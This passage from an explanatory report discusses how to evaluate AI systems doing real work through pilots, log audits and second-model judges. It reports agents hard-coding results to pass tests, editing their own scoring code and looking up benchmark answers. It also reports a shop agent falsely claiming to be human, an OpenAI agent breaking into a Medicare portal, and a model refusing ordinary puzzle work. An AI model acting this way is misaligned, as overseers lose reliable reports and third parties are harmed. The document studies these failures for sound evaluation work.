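It is also uncertain whether the AI solved as many problems as people did. When Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis hour by hour instead of day by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 percentage points in the share of eligible customers who came back with the same problem. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, while the seven-day follow-up was still running for the last chats.

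### When a person takes over too late

The AI finished only 35% of its chats without an escalation to its supervisor. The rest were escalated because monitoring software detected a request beyond the AI's ability or a frustrated customer, or because the supervisor decided to step in. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect in each group by matching 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start.

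They measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes, so the table converts their figures.

| What happened | Share of the AI's chats | Duration | Customers returning | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Software detected a request beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
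| The supervisor chose to step in | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

When the problem was technical, a person could usually rescue the chat, though it took extra time. Frustrated customers were much harder to win back. The software usually flagged these conversations late, and the workers who took over sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other escalated chats. Wang and colleagues think the workers made less effort because they saw little chance of saving the chat. Supervisors who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier, and ratings fell less.

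This part of the evidence is weaker than the main result, because nobody randomly assigned chats to early or late escalation. The matching accounted for the customer's opening message, the type of problem and the worker's record, but not for how the conversation would have developed. Some customers who became angry with the AI would have become angry with a person too. The claims office could test the timing directly by sending a random half of its customers to a person at the first sign of annoyance and the other half at the usual threshold.

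Late escalation also explains only part of the fall in ratings. Weighted by share of chats, the overall fall was about 0.45 points, and about two-thirds of it came from chats the AI finished alone. Those customers returned no more often than customers served by people, so Wang and colleagues suspect they disliked the AI's way of communicating. An office that counted every chat without an escalation as a success would have missed most of the fall.

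The AI in the experiment dates from 2024, and a current one would probably need less help. Results still need to be separated whatever the model, and Alibaba's other pilots support this. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI assistant that suggested diagnoses and solutions to Alibaba's service workers, who could ignore them. On average, chats became faster and ratings rose. But among the fifth of workers with the best prior ratings, ratings fell and more customers returned with the same problem. Ni and colleagues attribute this to disrupted routines, since these workers spent more time away from a chat when they used the assistant. The claims office should therefore also compare results for its strongest and weakest staff.

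### Reported and measured savings in the British government

Alibaba could measure the length of every chat. But in the British government's trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel, most of the evidence came from asking people how much time they had saved. Such answers may be unreliable, since the developers in METR's study thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

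The largest trial gave Copilot to 20,000 government employees from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, based on 7,115 survey responses. The answer options ranged from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", so nobody could report losing time. If the people who didn't respond saved nothing, the average for all participants was about nine minutes a day.

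The Department for Business and Trade took part in that trial and ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences. According to Microsoft's records, each person used Copilot an average of 72 times over 63 working days, or 1.14 times a day. At that rate, each use would have to save about 23 minutes to save 26 minutes a day. The two figures describe different groups, and the people who answered the larger survey were probably heavier users, but 26 minutes still seems too high for a typical licence holder.

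*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) makes a rare comparison of reported and observed time savings. Participants kept diaries of their tasks and estimated how long each would have taken without Copilot. Separately, evaluators timed six people with Copilot and five without it on set tasks, and an analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

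| Task | Saving per task in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 36 minutes | 25 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentations | None | 11 minutes | 19 minutes | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports or research | 48 minutes | 13 minutes | 42 minutes | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 4.3 | 4 |

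Summaries went well in both the diaries and the observations. For data analysis, diary writers reported saving a lot of time, but in the observed sessions the people with Copilot were slower and less accurate. They made presentations faster, but with far more mistakes. With only 11 people, differences in skill could explain much of this, so the observations justify more careful measurement but not a conclusion about Copilot.

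The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, though it collected little data on this. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in the work of those who had it.

A later evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), added a comparison group. The department surveyed 1,716 employees with Copilot and 2,535 without it about their work, and adjusted for differences in their jobs and their attitudes to AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. This is better evidence than a survey of users alone, but it still relies on what people said about their own time. The department also hadn't assigned the licences at random or measured anything before the trial began.

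All three evaluations concern Copilot as an assistant, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if it did a job alone. Their main lesson for the claims office is to use its existing records of when each claim opens and closes, together with timed samples of staff work, before it relies on a survey.

### A pilot designed to find failures

Evaluators can also use a pilot to look for unexpected failures instead of estimating an average. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers in a chat channel, while Andon Labs staff filled the fridge. The customers were Anthropic employees, and many tried to make the model misbehave.

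The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15. For a day or so, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver goods while wearing a blue blazer, a failure that few people designing a test would have thought to check for.

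Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Claudius now had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers this requirement one of the most useful changes. A second AI agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after Anthropic added it, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

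Other failures still required people to step in. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign an onion contract that American law forbids, and Claudius offered an employee a security guard job at less than the minimum wage.

Anthropic made many changes at once and had no comparison shop, so it can't tell how much each one contributed. By the second phase, customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which probably made the shop look more robust than it was. When employees' attempts to trick it slowed down, Anthropic brought in reporters from the *Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things for free. The claims office could also hire a few people to submit misleading claims during the pilot, with a limit on what the model can pay out.

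Andon Labs has since gone further with its own shop in San Francisco, where an AI manager called Luna has ordered goods, set prices and planned shifts for human employees since April 2026. After five months, the shop had just over $60,000 left of its initial $100,000, according to the German trade site etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Revenue was about $20,000, roughly equal to the fees for the AI alone. Andon Labs also had to intervene several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law.

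Managing people exposed problems that the office fridge had not. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but forgotten it, and dismissed the employee only after someone reminded it. A short pilot might have ended before Luna forgot the policy or the employee was late that often.

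### What pilots miss

Pilots often involve more willing people and easier work than a full deployment would. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers received about 70% of the licences and returned 82% of the diaries. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between volunteers and randomly chosen participants, which is reassuring, but only about 54 diaries came from the random group. At Alibaba, the AI handled only standard requests, so the results can't support a decision about the other 94% of chats.

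A pilot also gets attention that later disappears. Managers read the weekly figures, the supplier answers questions within the hour, and staff watch the model closely because it is new. At Alibaba, eligible chats were a small part of each worker's day. A worker who supervises ten conversations at once may take longer to notice a frustrated customer, and late escalations went worst. The benefits of a pilot can disappear too. If Alibaba had cut staff because the workload was lighter, the remaining workers might have had no extra attention for their other chats. Before expanding, the office can run the model for a month with only the supervision it intends to pay for permanently.

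A pilot is likely to miss rare failures. By the rule of three, 500 pilot claims without a disaster would still be consistent with up to 120 disasters a year among 20,000 claims. Hired testers can find some of these failures sooner, but they can't show how often they would happen in ordinary work.

Staff may lose skills too slowly for a pilot to detect. Wang and colleagues warn that people who only supervise an AI could gradually lose touch with customers' problems, but their experiment lasted 17 days and couldn't test this. Before the pilot, the claims office could have its staff settle a set of difficult claims without the model, then repeat the test with similar claims every six months to see whether their error rate rises.

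Finally, a pilot can overstate the benefit of an AI system by counting extra output that nobody needed. In the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade, people at first seemed to save an average of 1.5 hours each time they made an image with Copilot. The evaluators then counted the time as a loss if nobody used the image or if the person had made it only because Copilot was available, and the average saving became a loss of half an hour. Similarly, Ni and colleagues found that chats became faster and more pleasant, but customers returned with the same problem as often as before. The claims office should therefore divide the full cost of the pilot by the number of claims that stay closed with the right amount paid, rather than judge success by the number of letters sent or claims closed per day.

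## Auditing the record of work already done

By the end of its pilot, the claims office has a record of every claim the model handled. A log audit checks a sample of those claims. It requires no new claims, puts no further customers at risk and can continue for as long as the model is in use. The office can audit its staff's old claims in the same way to get the staff error rate it needs for the break-even calculation.

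### What the record has to contain

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into inputs, execution and outputs. For an insurance claim, the inputs are the file as the model received it, the model's instructions and the tools it could use. The execution is every step the model took, including each request to a tool, what the tool returned and any error messages. The outputs are the decision, the payment and the letter. The office should add the time of each step, the later outcome of the claim and the exact version of the model.

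Some suppliers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, according to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), a large comparison of AI agents. The office should therefore record the most precise version label the supplier provides and regularly rerun the same few claims to catch unannounced changes.

The harness should write the log, not the model. Suppose the agent writes in its closing note on a luggage claim that it checked the policy register. That note is another self-report, because the model could have written it without opening the register. If the harness logged a request to the register at 10:42 and the response, that log is evidence beyond the model's own report, because the harness records every request, whether or not it makes the agent look good. Smyth and colleagues used such records to expose false claims of a full review.

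The log also includes the agent's comments and reasoning, which are still self-report, though they can reveal an intention before the agent acts on it. The office should keep the log where the agent can't edit it. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that changed the code that scored them so that it reported success.

### Drawing and marking the sample

The auditors first define what counts as an error. It can be an error of outcome, such as paying the wrong amount, or an error of process, such as paying the right amount without opening the invoice. The process error does no harm this time but may cause a wrong payment on the next claim. A severity scale distinguishes the two. Mohl and colleagues scored faults in benchmark runs from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no evidence of a fault, 1 meant ambiguous evidence, 2 meant a clear fault that did not affect the result, and 3 meant a clear fault that did.

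The purpose of the audit determines which mistakes the auditors can tolerate. If they are looking for rare disasters, such as a deleted database, Kirgis and colleagues advise them to miss as few as possible, since people can quickly dismiss false alarms. If they are estimating an error rate, both missed errors and false alarms distort the result.

A computer then draws a random sample from all the cases the model handled, including refusals and cases nobody complained about. The auditors add a second random sample from high-risk cases, such as refusals and large payments.

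The reviewers should decide each case without knowing the model's decision, so a clerk gives them the file without the model's decision, letter or notes. Once they have decided the claim, they compare their decision with the model's and open the log to see how the model reached its own. The office keeps a list of the sampled cases and looks at them again after six and twelve months, in case a later outcome has shown that a decision was wrong.

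### A sample of 400 from 100,000 cases

Suppose a large insurer's AI system settles 100,000 cases in a month, and reviewers find 8 errors in a random sample of 400. The estimated error rate is 2%, or 2,000 cases. The Wilson interval, which works well for small error rates, has these limits:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.02, *n* = 400 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 1.0% to 3.9%, so the system probably got between 1,000 and 3,900 cases wrong.

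In the same month, 300 customers complained. Dividing 300 by 100,000 gives an error rate of 0.3%. If that were the true rate, the sample would contain about one error, and the chance of finding eight or more would be less than 1 in 20,000. Even if every complaint concerned a real error, customers reported only about 15% of the estimated 2,000 errors. The other affected customers may not have noticed, may have gained from the mistake or may have given up.

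At 15 minutes per case, the audit takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, or six cents for each case the system settled. A smaller office pays much more per case, because the width of the interval depends mainly on the sample size. The claims office handles 20,000 claims a year, or about 1,700 a month, and would need to review around 330 of a month's claims to match this precision. It would do better to spread 400 reviews over a year.

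Reviewers make mistakes too. If they catch a share *s* of the real errors and wrongly fault a share *f* of the good cases, an observed rate *q* implies a true rate of

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If reviewers catch 80% of errors and never mark a correct case as an error, the observed error rate of 2% means the true rate is 2.5%. If they also mark 1% of correct cases as errors, the true rate is only 1.3%. A second reviewer should therefore check every case marked as an error, only eight in this example, and some of those marked as correct.

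The sample of 400 has too few high-risk cases to estimate their error rate precisely. Suppose high-risk cases make up 5% of the total, so the sample contains 20, and suppose 4 of the sample's 8 errors are among those 20. The error rate for high-risk cases could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. Reviewing another 180 high-risk cases costs $2,700 and might give the following results.

| Type of case | Share of all cases | Cases reviewed | Errors | Error rate |
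|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 380 | 4 | 1.1% |
| High-risk | 5% | 200 | 30 | 15% |

The interval for high-risk cases now runs from 11% to 21%, which is enough to return them to staff. Weighting the two rates by their shares, as in the held-out test, gives 0.95 × 1.05% + 0.05 × 15%, or 1.75%, for the whole system.

### When only some outcomes come to light

Complaints are an example of what statisticians call selective labels, where an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge grants bail. Medical records contain test results only for patients a doctor chose to test, and those patients may have been in more pain than their files show. In both examples, the cases with known outcomes differ from the rest, partly in ways that nobody recorded.

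An insurer that learns about errors only from paid claims will miss wrongful refusals. Suppose a model approves 80,000 claims, of which 1% turn out to be fraudulent, and refuses 20,000, of which 10% were valid. The insurer sees 800 errors and reports an error rate of 1%. The model also made 2,000 wrongful refusals, so its real error rate is 2.8%. A stricter model that paid fewer fraudulent claims but refused more valid ones would look better on this record.

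The record can also make a system look worse than it is. If staff check only the claims the model escalates, they see its provisional answers on the hardest cases. They might find that 20% of those answers are wrong, even though the model is wrong on only 1% of the claims it settles alone.

The random audit sample is the simplest remedy, because reviewers decide what the right answer was even where no outcome exists. The office can investigate a small random sample of refused claims as thoroughly as if it were about to pay them. But reviewers cannot establish whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

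In such cases, a method called contraction relies on some people being more lenient than others. Suppose two handlers each receive 1,000 similar claims at random. The lenient handler approves 900, of which 45 prove fraudulent, and the strict handler approves 800, of which 32 prove fraudulent. The model ranks the lenient handler's 900 approved claims by risk and removes the riskiest 100. If those 100 include 20 of the 45 frauds, 25 remain among the other 800 claims. The model has then done better than the strict handler at the same approval rate, and the comparison used only claims with known outcomes.

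Contraction works even if the handlers relied on impressions that aren't in the files. But it requires that nobody steered difficult claims to one handler, and it can't show how the model would have treated the 100 claims that even the lenient handler refused.

### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs revealed

For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. They then used language models to search some of the logs for particular behaviours. The main analysis covered 1,634 runs on three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), CORE-Bench (scientific programming) and SciCode (also scientific programming). People checked a sample of the runs that the language models had flagged.

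In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent found the answer online, either in the published benchmark data or in a research paper. On the scientific tasks, some agents wrote a plausible result straight into their code to pass the automatic tests. People checked only flagged runs, so agents could have looked up answers in more than eight cases.

The logs also showed that a harness supplied with the customer-service benchmark had worked examples in its instructions, some of which were actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues discovered the leak only after paying for the runs and had to leave that harness out of their results.

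Scores can also hide how much harm a failure would cause. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a benchmark scores as zero, the same as when an agent reports that it can't complete the booking. In the claims office, a mistake like the wrong card would cause a loss, while a report that the agent couldn't finish would lead to an escalation.

Other findings suggest that the scores understated what the models could do. In roughly 40% of the failed runs on the three benchmarks, the agent had met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench and the harness gave conflicting instructions for when the agent couldn't find an answer, so some agents that meant to abstain were marked wrong.

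Agents that checked their results, for example by writing tests or comparing sources, were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. This doesn't prove that checking caused the success, because easier tasks may leave more room for checking. The claims office can make the same comparison with its own logs. If the model gets 5% of claims wrong when it leaves a document unopened and 1% wrong when it opens them all, the risk ratio is 5. Large files could explain both the unopened documents and the errors, so the office should test a rule that forces the model to open every document before relying on that rule.

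The newest models in the comparison were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the rates may not apply to current systems. Shao and colleagues found in 2026 that looked-up answers were still a problem.

### A model that refused instead of failing

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a review of 6,390 logs from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model had made 10 attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles. The newest models from two developers had each solved 55% of the puzzles at least once. The institute wanted to know whether such figures reflected what the models could do.

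Its researchers began by reading failed attempts at ten of the puzzles and noticed that one model, which they call B4, often refused to work. They then counted the messages in every log and found that about 30% of B4's logs were around 800 messages long. In those logs, 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent this through the tool for submitting solutions, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Each refusal counted as a wrong answer, and the harness prompted it to try again.

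B4's score therefore mixed inability with unwillingness, and the institute could not judge whether the model could solve the puzzles it had refused. Other models gave up partway, stopped using their tools and wrote long farewells, including one that began "My dearest friend". Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the researchers had set it to high. A principal who saw only the scores might reject a model that needed different instructions or settings.

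The institute acknowledges that it had no fixed procedure for choosing which logs to read, did not validate the labels a language model gave to messages, and can't say how many failures better instructions would prevent. The finding about B4 is more reliable than those labels because it comes from counting nearly identical messages. The claims office can copy the method with little effort by sorting its logs by length and reading the longest and shortest ones first.

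### Would better tests be enough?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate an agent credibly without analysing its logs. A test score alone can't confirm that it reflects the agent's ability, that this ability will carry over to real work, or that the agent won't do anything dangerous along the way, but a principal who relies on the score assumes all three.

They illustrate the point with the airline customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues also used. After removing the faulty tasks, they examined 13 in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on solving tasks in all five attempts. In the logs, however, GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often, a difference that an airline comparing only the scores would have missed.

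Kirgis and colleagues doubt that test designers can close every shortcut and correct every faulty answer, though they accept in principle that doing so would make a pass reliable and spare people from reading thousands of pages of logs. As tasks become longer and agents more capable, agents will find routes that the designers did not foresee. The logs record which route an agent took, so they also help designers close it. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has used logs in this way, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

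The reply is persuasive for agents with many tools and long tasks, but "necessary" is too strong as a general claim. Jain measured the effect of shortcuts by blocking access to the web and comparing scores, which requires no log reading once somebody knows what to block. A test could also count wrongful refunds directly. A log adds little when a task is short, has one checkable answer and gives the agent no access to anything else. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that make tools for reading logs, so they have some stake in the conclusion.

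Kirgis and colleagues argue that an unexpected shortcut isn't a success just because it works, in response to the objection that results are what matter. A test is supposed to predict later performance, they say, and a shortcut may stop working when the surroundings change. For example, an agent that copies last year's settlement letter gets the right answer only when such a letter exists.

Critics also point out that people can't read logs on this scale, and that using language models to read them brings back the problem of trusting a model's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues respond that looking for one defined behaviour in a finished log is easier than doing the work, and that people can check the labels on a sample.

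The argument for better tests is weaker once an AI system is doing real work. Live claims don't come with known correct answers, and the office can't design them the way it could design test cases. It has to find out what the system did with the claims it received.

### What a log audit misses

A log covers only work that somebody has already delegated. Before its first trial, the claims office has no log of the model handling its claims, and afterwards the log covers only the types of claim the office chose to hand over.

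The record also omits anything that happened outside the software. If a customer explains by phone that the suitcase belonged to her sister, and nobody enters this in the file, the reviewer will judge the claim on the same incomplete facts the model had. Some suppliers don't release their models' full reasoning. Customers who abandon the online claim form may leave no case to sample.

Many of the logs in the AI Security Institute's review were longer than 10,000 words, and 10,000 words take 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 400 such logs in full would take 267 hours and cost $16,000, on top of the time needed to judge the decisions. The office can instead read the full logs of the errors and of a random tenth of the rest.

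Logs of insurance claims also contain bank details, medical letters and photographs of people's homes. Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details and giving outside auditors controlled access. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, a reviewer who can't see the names may not notice that a payment went to the wrong person.

Finally, a log prevents harm only if somebody reads it in time. On 19 June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI began reviewing its earlier runs only after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026; IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the company had documented the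 break-in by 12 August, after a review spanning billions of runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct what the agent had done, but nobody at the company noticed the intrusion for almost eight weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's own systems had not detected it either. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In its September email, OpenAI also reported no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved.

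The AI Security Institute reacted much faster when one of its own test agents proposed a malicious change to a public software project. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and the institute ended all its evaluation runs within an hour of the alert.

The insurer with 100,000 cases a month can detect a rise in errors sooner, at no extra cost, by reviewing 100 cases a week instead of 400 at the end of the month. If it investigates whenever a weekly sample contains six or more errors, a system that stays at its usual 2% error rate will cause a false alarm less than once a year on average. If a new version raises the rate to 8%, the first full week's sample has an 82% chance of triggering an investigation. Even a week's delay is too long for large payments, so staff should still approve those before they are made.

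## Having a second model review the work

Staff can approve the largest payments, but the claims office can't afford to have people check every claim before the money goes out. A second model could read every claim file, along with the first model's decision and letter, and look for mistakes. The office can use this reviewer as a critic, which sends work back for revision. It can also use the reviewer as a judge, which estimates how much of the work is good, though a model that is useful as a critic can be bad at this.

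### Critics and judges

The Center for AI Safety added a second agent to criticise drafts for the Remote Labor Index because the agents doing the projects overrated their own output and seldom examined it critically. The second agent opened the finished files, took screenshots and compared the result with the client's brief. The Center reports that this loop of criticism and revision improved the results, but it doesn't say by how much.

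A critic can miss many faults and still help. Suppose the claims model gets 80 of 1,000 claims wrong. The critic sends back 40 of those, along with 46 that the model had got right. If the model corrects 30 of the 40 and gets 2 of the 46 wrong on the second attempt, the number of errors falls from 80 to 52.

The critic's final approval is much weaker evidence. The loop runs until the critic finds no more faults, so it ends up approving nearly every claim, including most of the 52 that are still wrong. Most of the remaining faults are ones this critic can't detect. To estimate the error rate, the office needs a judge whose accuracy it has measured and that wasn't used in the revisions.

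### Correcting a judge's pass rate

To measure them, experts mark a random sample of the work without seeing the judge's verdicts. The office then calculates the share of good work that the judge passes, *g*, and the share of bad work that it passes, *b*. The judge's overall pass rate, *p*, then gives the true share of good work, *θ*, by the same correction as for human reviewers' mistakes in a log audit:

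*θ* = (*p* − *b*) / (*g* − *b*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose a judge passes 18% of a system's deliverables. If it passes 90% of good ones and 10% of bad ones, the share that is actually good is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%. Of 100 deliverables, 10 are good and the judge passes 9 of them, but it also passes 9 of the 90 bad ones, so half of its approvals are wrong. If it instead passes 12% of bad ones, the share that is actually good is 0.06/0.78, or about 7.7%. Experts would have to mark about 860 bad deliverables to measure the share of them the judge passes to within two percentage points.

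A judge's uncorrected pass rate makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge that passes 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. Its pass rate is too high when less than 75% of the work is good and too low when more than 75% is. A model that settles 96% of claims correctly would get a pass rate of 87.6%.

If experts have to mark a sample anyway, the office could use their marks without a judge. Suppose they mark 200 random deliverables and 10% are good. The marks alone give a 95% interval of about 4 points either way. Using them instead to calibrate a judge with *g* at 90% and *b* at 10% gives an interval of about 5 points either way, even if the judge then reviews an unlimited number of deliverables. By the formula in Lee and colleagues, such a judge gives a more precise estimate than the marks alone only if between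 17% and 83% of the work is good.

For a claims model that is right 96% of the time, the judge would have to be right on about 97% of good claims and about 97% of bad ones to save any human marking. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more capable than the system it judges, no correction can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half.

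The correction fails when a judge finds no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions. The judge reported a defect rate of 0% where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a pass rate of 100%, the formula gives a true pass rate of 100% or more, whatever the judge's error rates. In the same study, the judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found.

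### Why calibration has to be repeated

The correction assumes that *g* and *b* are the same for the new work as for the marked sample. Researchers often have to assume this without being able to check it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. On a marked set, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The marked set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the study had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs.

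In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption by having the same judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and measuring the difference between *g* and *b*. This difference is 100 points for a perfect judge and zero for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a difference of 38 points for Qwen's answers but only 9 for Gemma's. On mathematics questions, the figures were closer, at 52 and 40.

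The formula divides by *g* − *b*, so when that difference is small, any mistake in the calibration is magnified. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using the same error rates for both models led to an apparently confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In some of his simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. The office should therefore have experts mark a new sample whenever it replaces the claims model or the judge.

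### The Remote Labor Index judge

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge because having people mark its freelance projects was becoming expensive. The judge, an agent based on a frontier model, opened the AI system's files and the freelancer's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center set a single threshold so that the judge's pass rate on four older systems matched the human pass rate of 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models.

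| Systems judged | Passed by people | Passed by the judge | Bad work the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older systems | 3.3% | About 3% | At most about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | At least 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | At least 11% |

The last column follows from the other two. People rejected 93.75% of GPT-5.5's projects. Even if the judge passed every project that people accepted, it must also have passed rejected projects amounting to 11.65% of the total, which is at least about 12% of the rejected projects (11.65/93.75). The judge was at least three times as likely to pass bad work from the newer models as from the older ones. Correcting GPT-5.5's score with the older systems' error rates would have given an estimated acceptance rate of at least 15%, more than twice the real rate of 6.25%.

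Matching the average pass rate didn't fully calibrate the judge, because the judge and people could each pass 3.3% of the projects without passing any of the same ones.

The judge ranked the models largely in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone delegating work could use it to choose which two of six models to test with people, but not to decide whether either is good enough. If a design firm needed a pass rate of 15% to break even, relying on the judge would have led it to approve both newer models, and it would have lost money on both.

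The Center attributes the judge's errors to its lack of the skills that the work requires. To assess a 3D model properly, a reviewer has to open it in professional software and use that software well enough to inspect the geometry. Today's agents are weakest at this kind of computer use. Any judge that looked only at GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom would miss how crude the underlying 3D model was. The explanation is plausible, but the Center didn't test it, for example by giving the judge better tools and measuring whether it made fewer errors.

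OpenAI had less trouble with the automated grader for GDPval, whose tasks mostly produce documents. According to the Center, that grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. OpenAI still didn't consider the grader a full substitute for the experts.

### Why two models make the same mistakes

A judge can also miss a mistake because it would make the same one. If both models wrongly treat unattended luggage as covered by a travel policy, the judge will approve a payment it should reject. Mistakes that two systems tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

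*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, and in a separate set of 349 models the difference was 7 percentage points. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from tempting wrong options, or from faulty answer keys that make two correct models look wrong together.

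Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, marking other models' answers against its own. The judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Several judges also clearly favoured models from the same company.

The last result resembles self-preference, a judge's tendency to give its own output higher marks than it deserves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that the bias extends to any model that resembles the judge. They measured similarity with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

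CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same answer if each draws one according to the probabilities it assigns, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If the two models being compared actually agree 75% of the time, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. Unrelated models score 0, and identical, fully confident models score 1.

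Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy (the remaining correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% correct compared with 41%.

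Models share errors outside exam questions too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed it. By the formula for grouped cases, three forecasts with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

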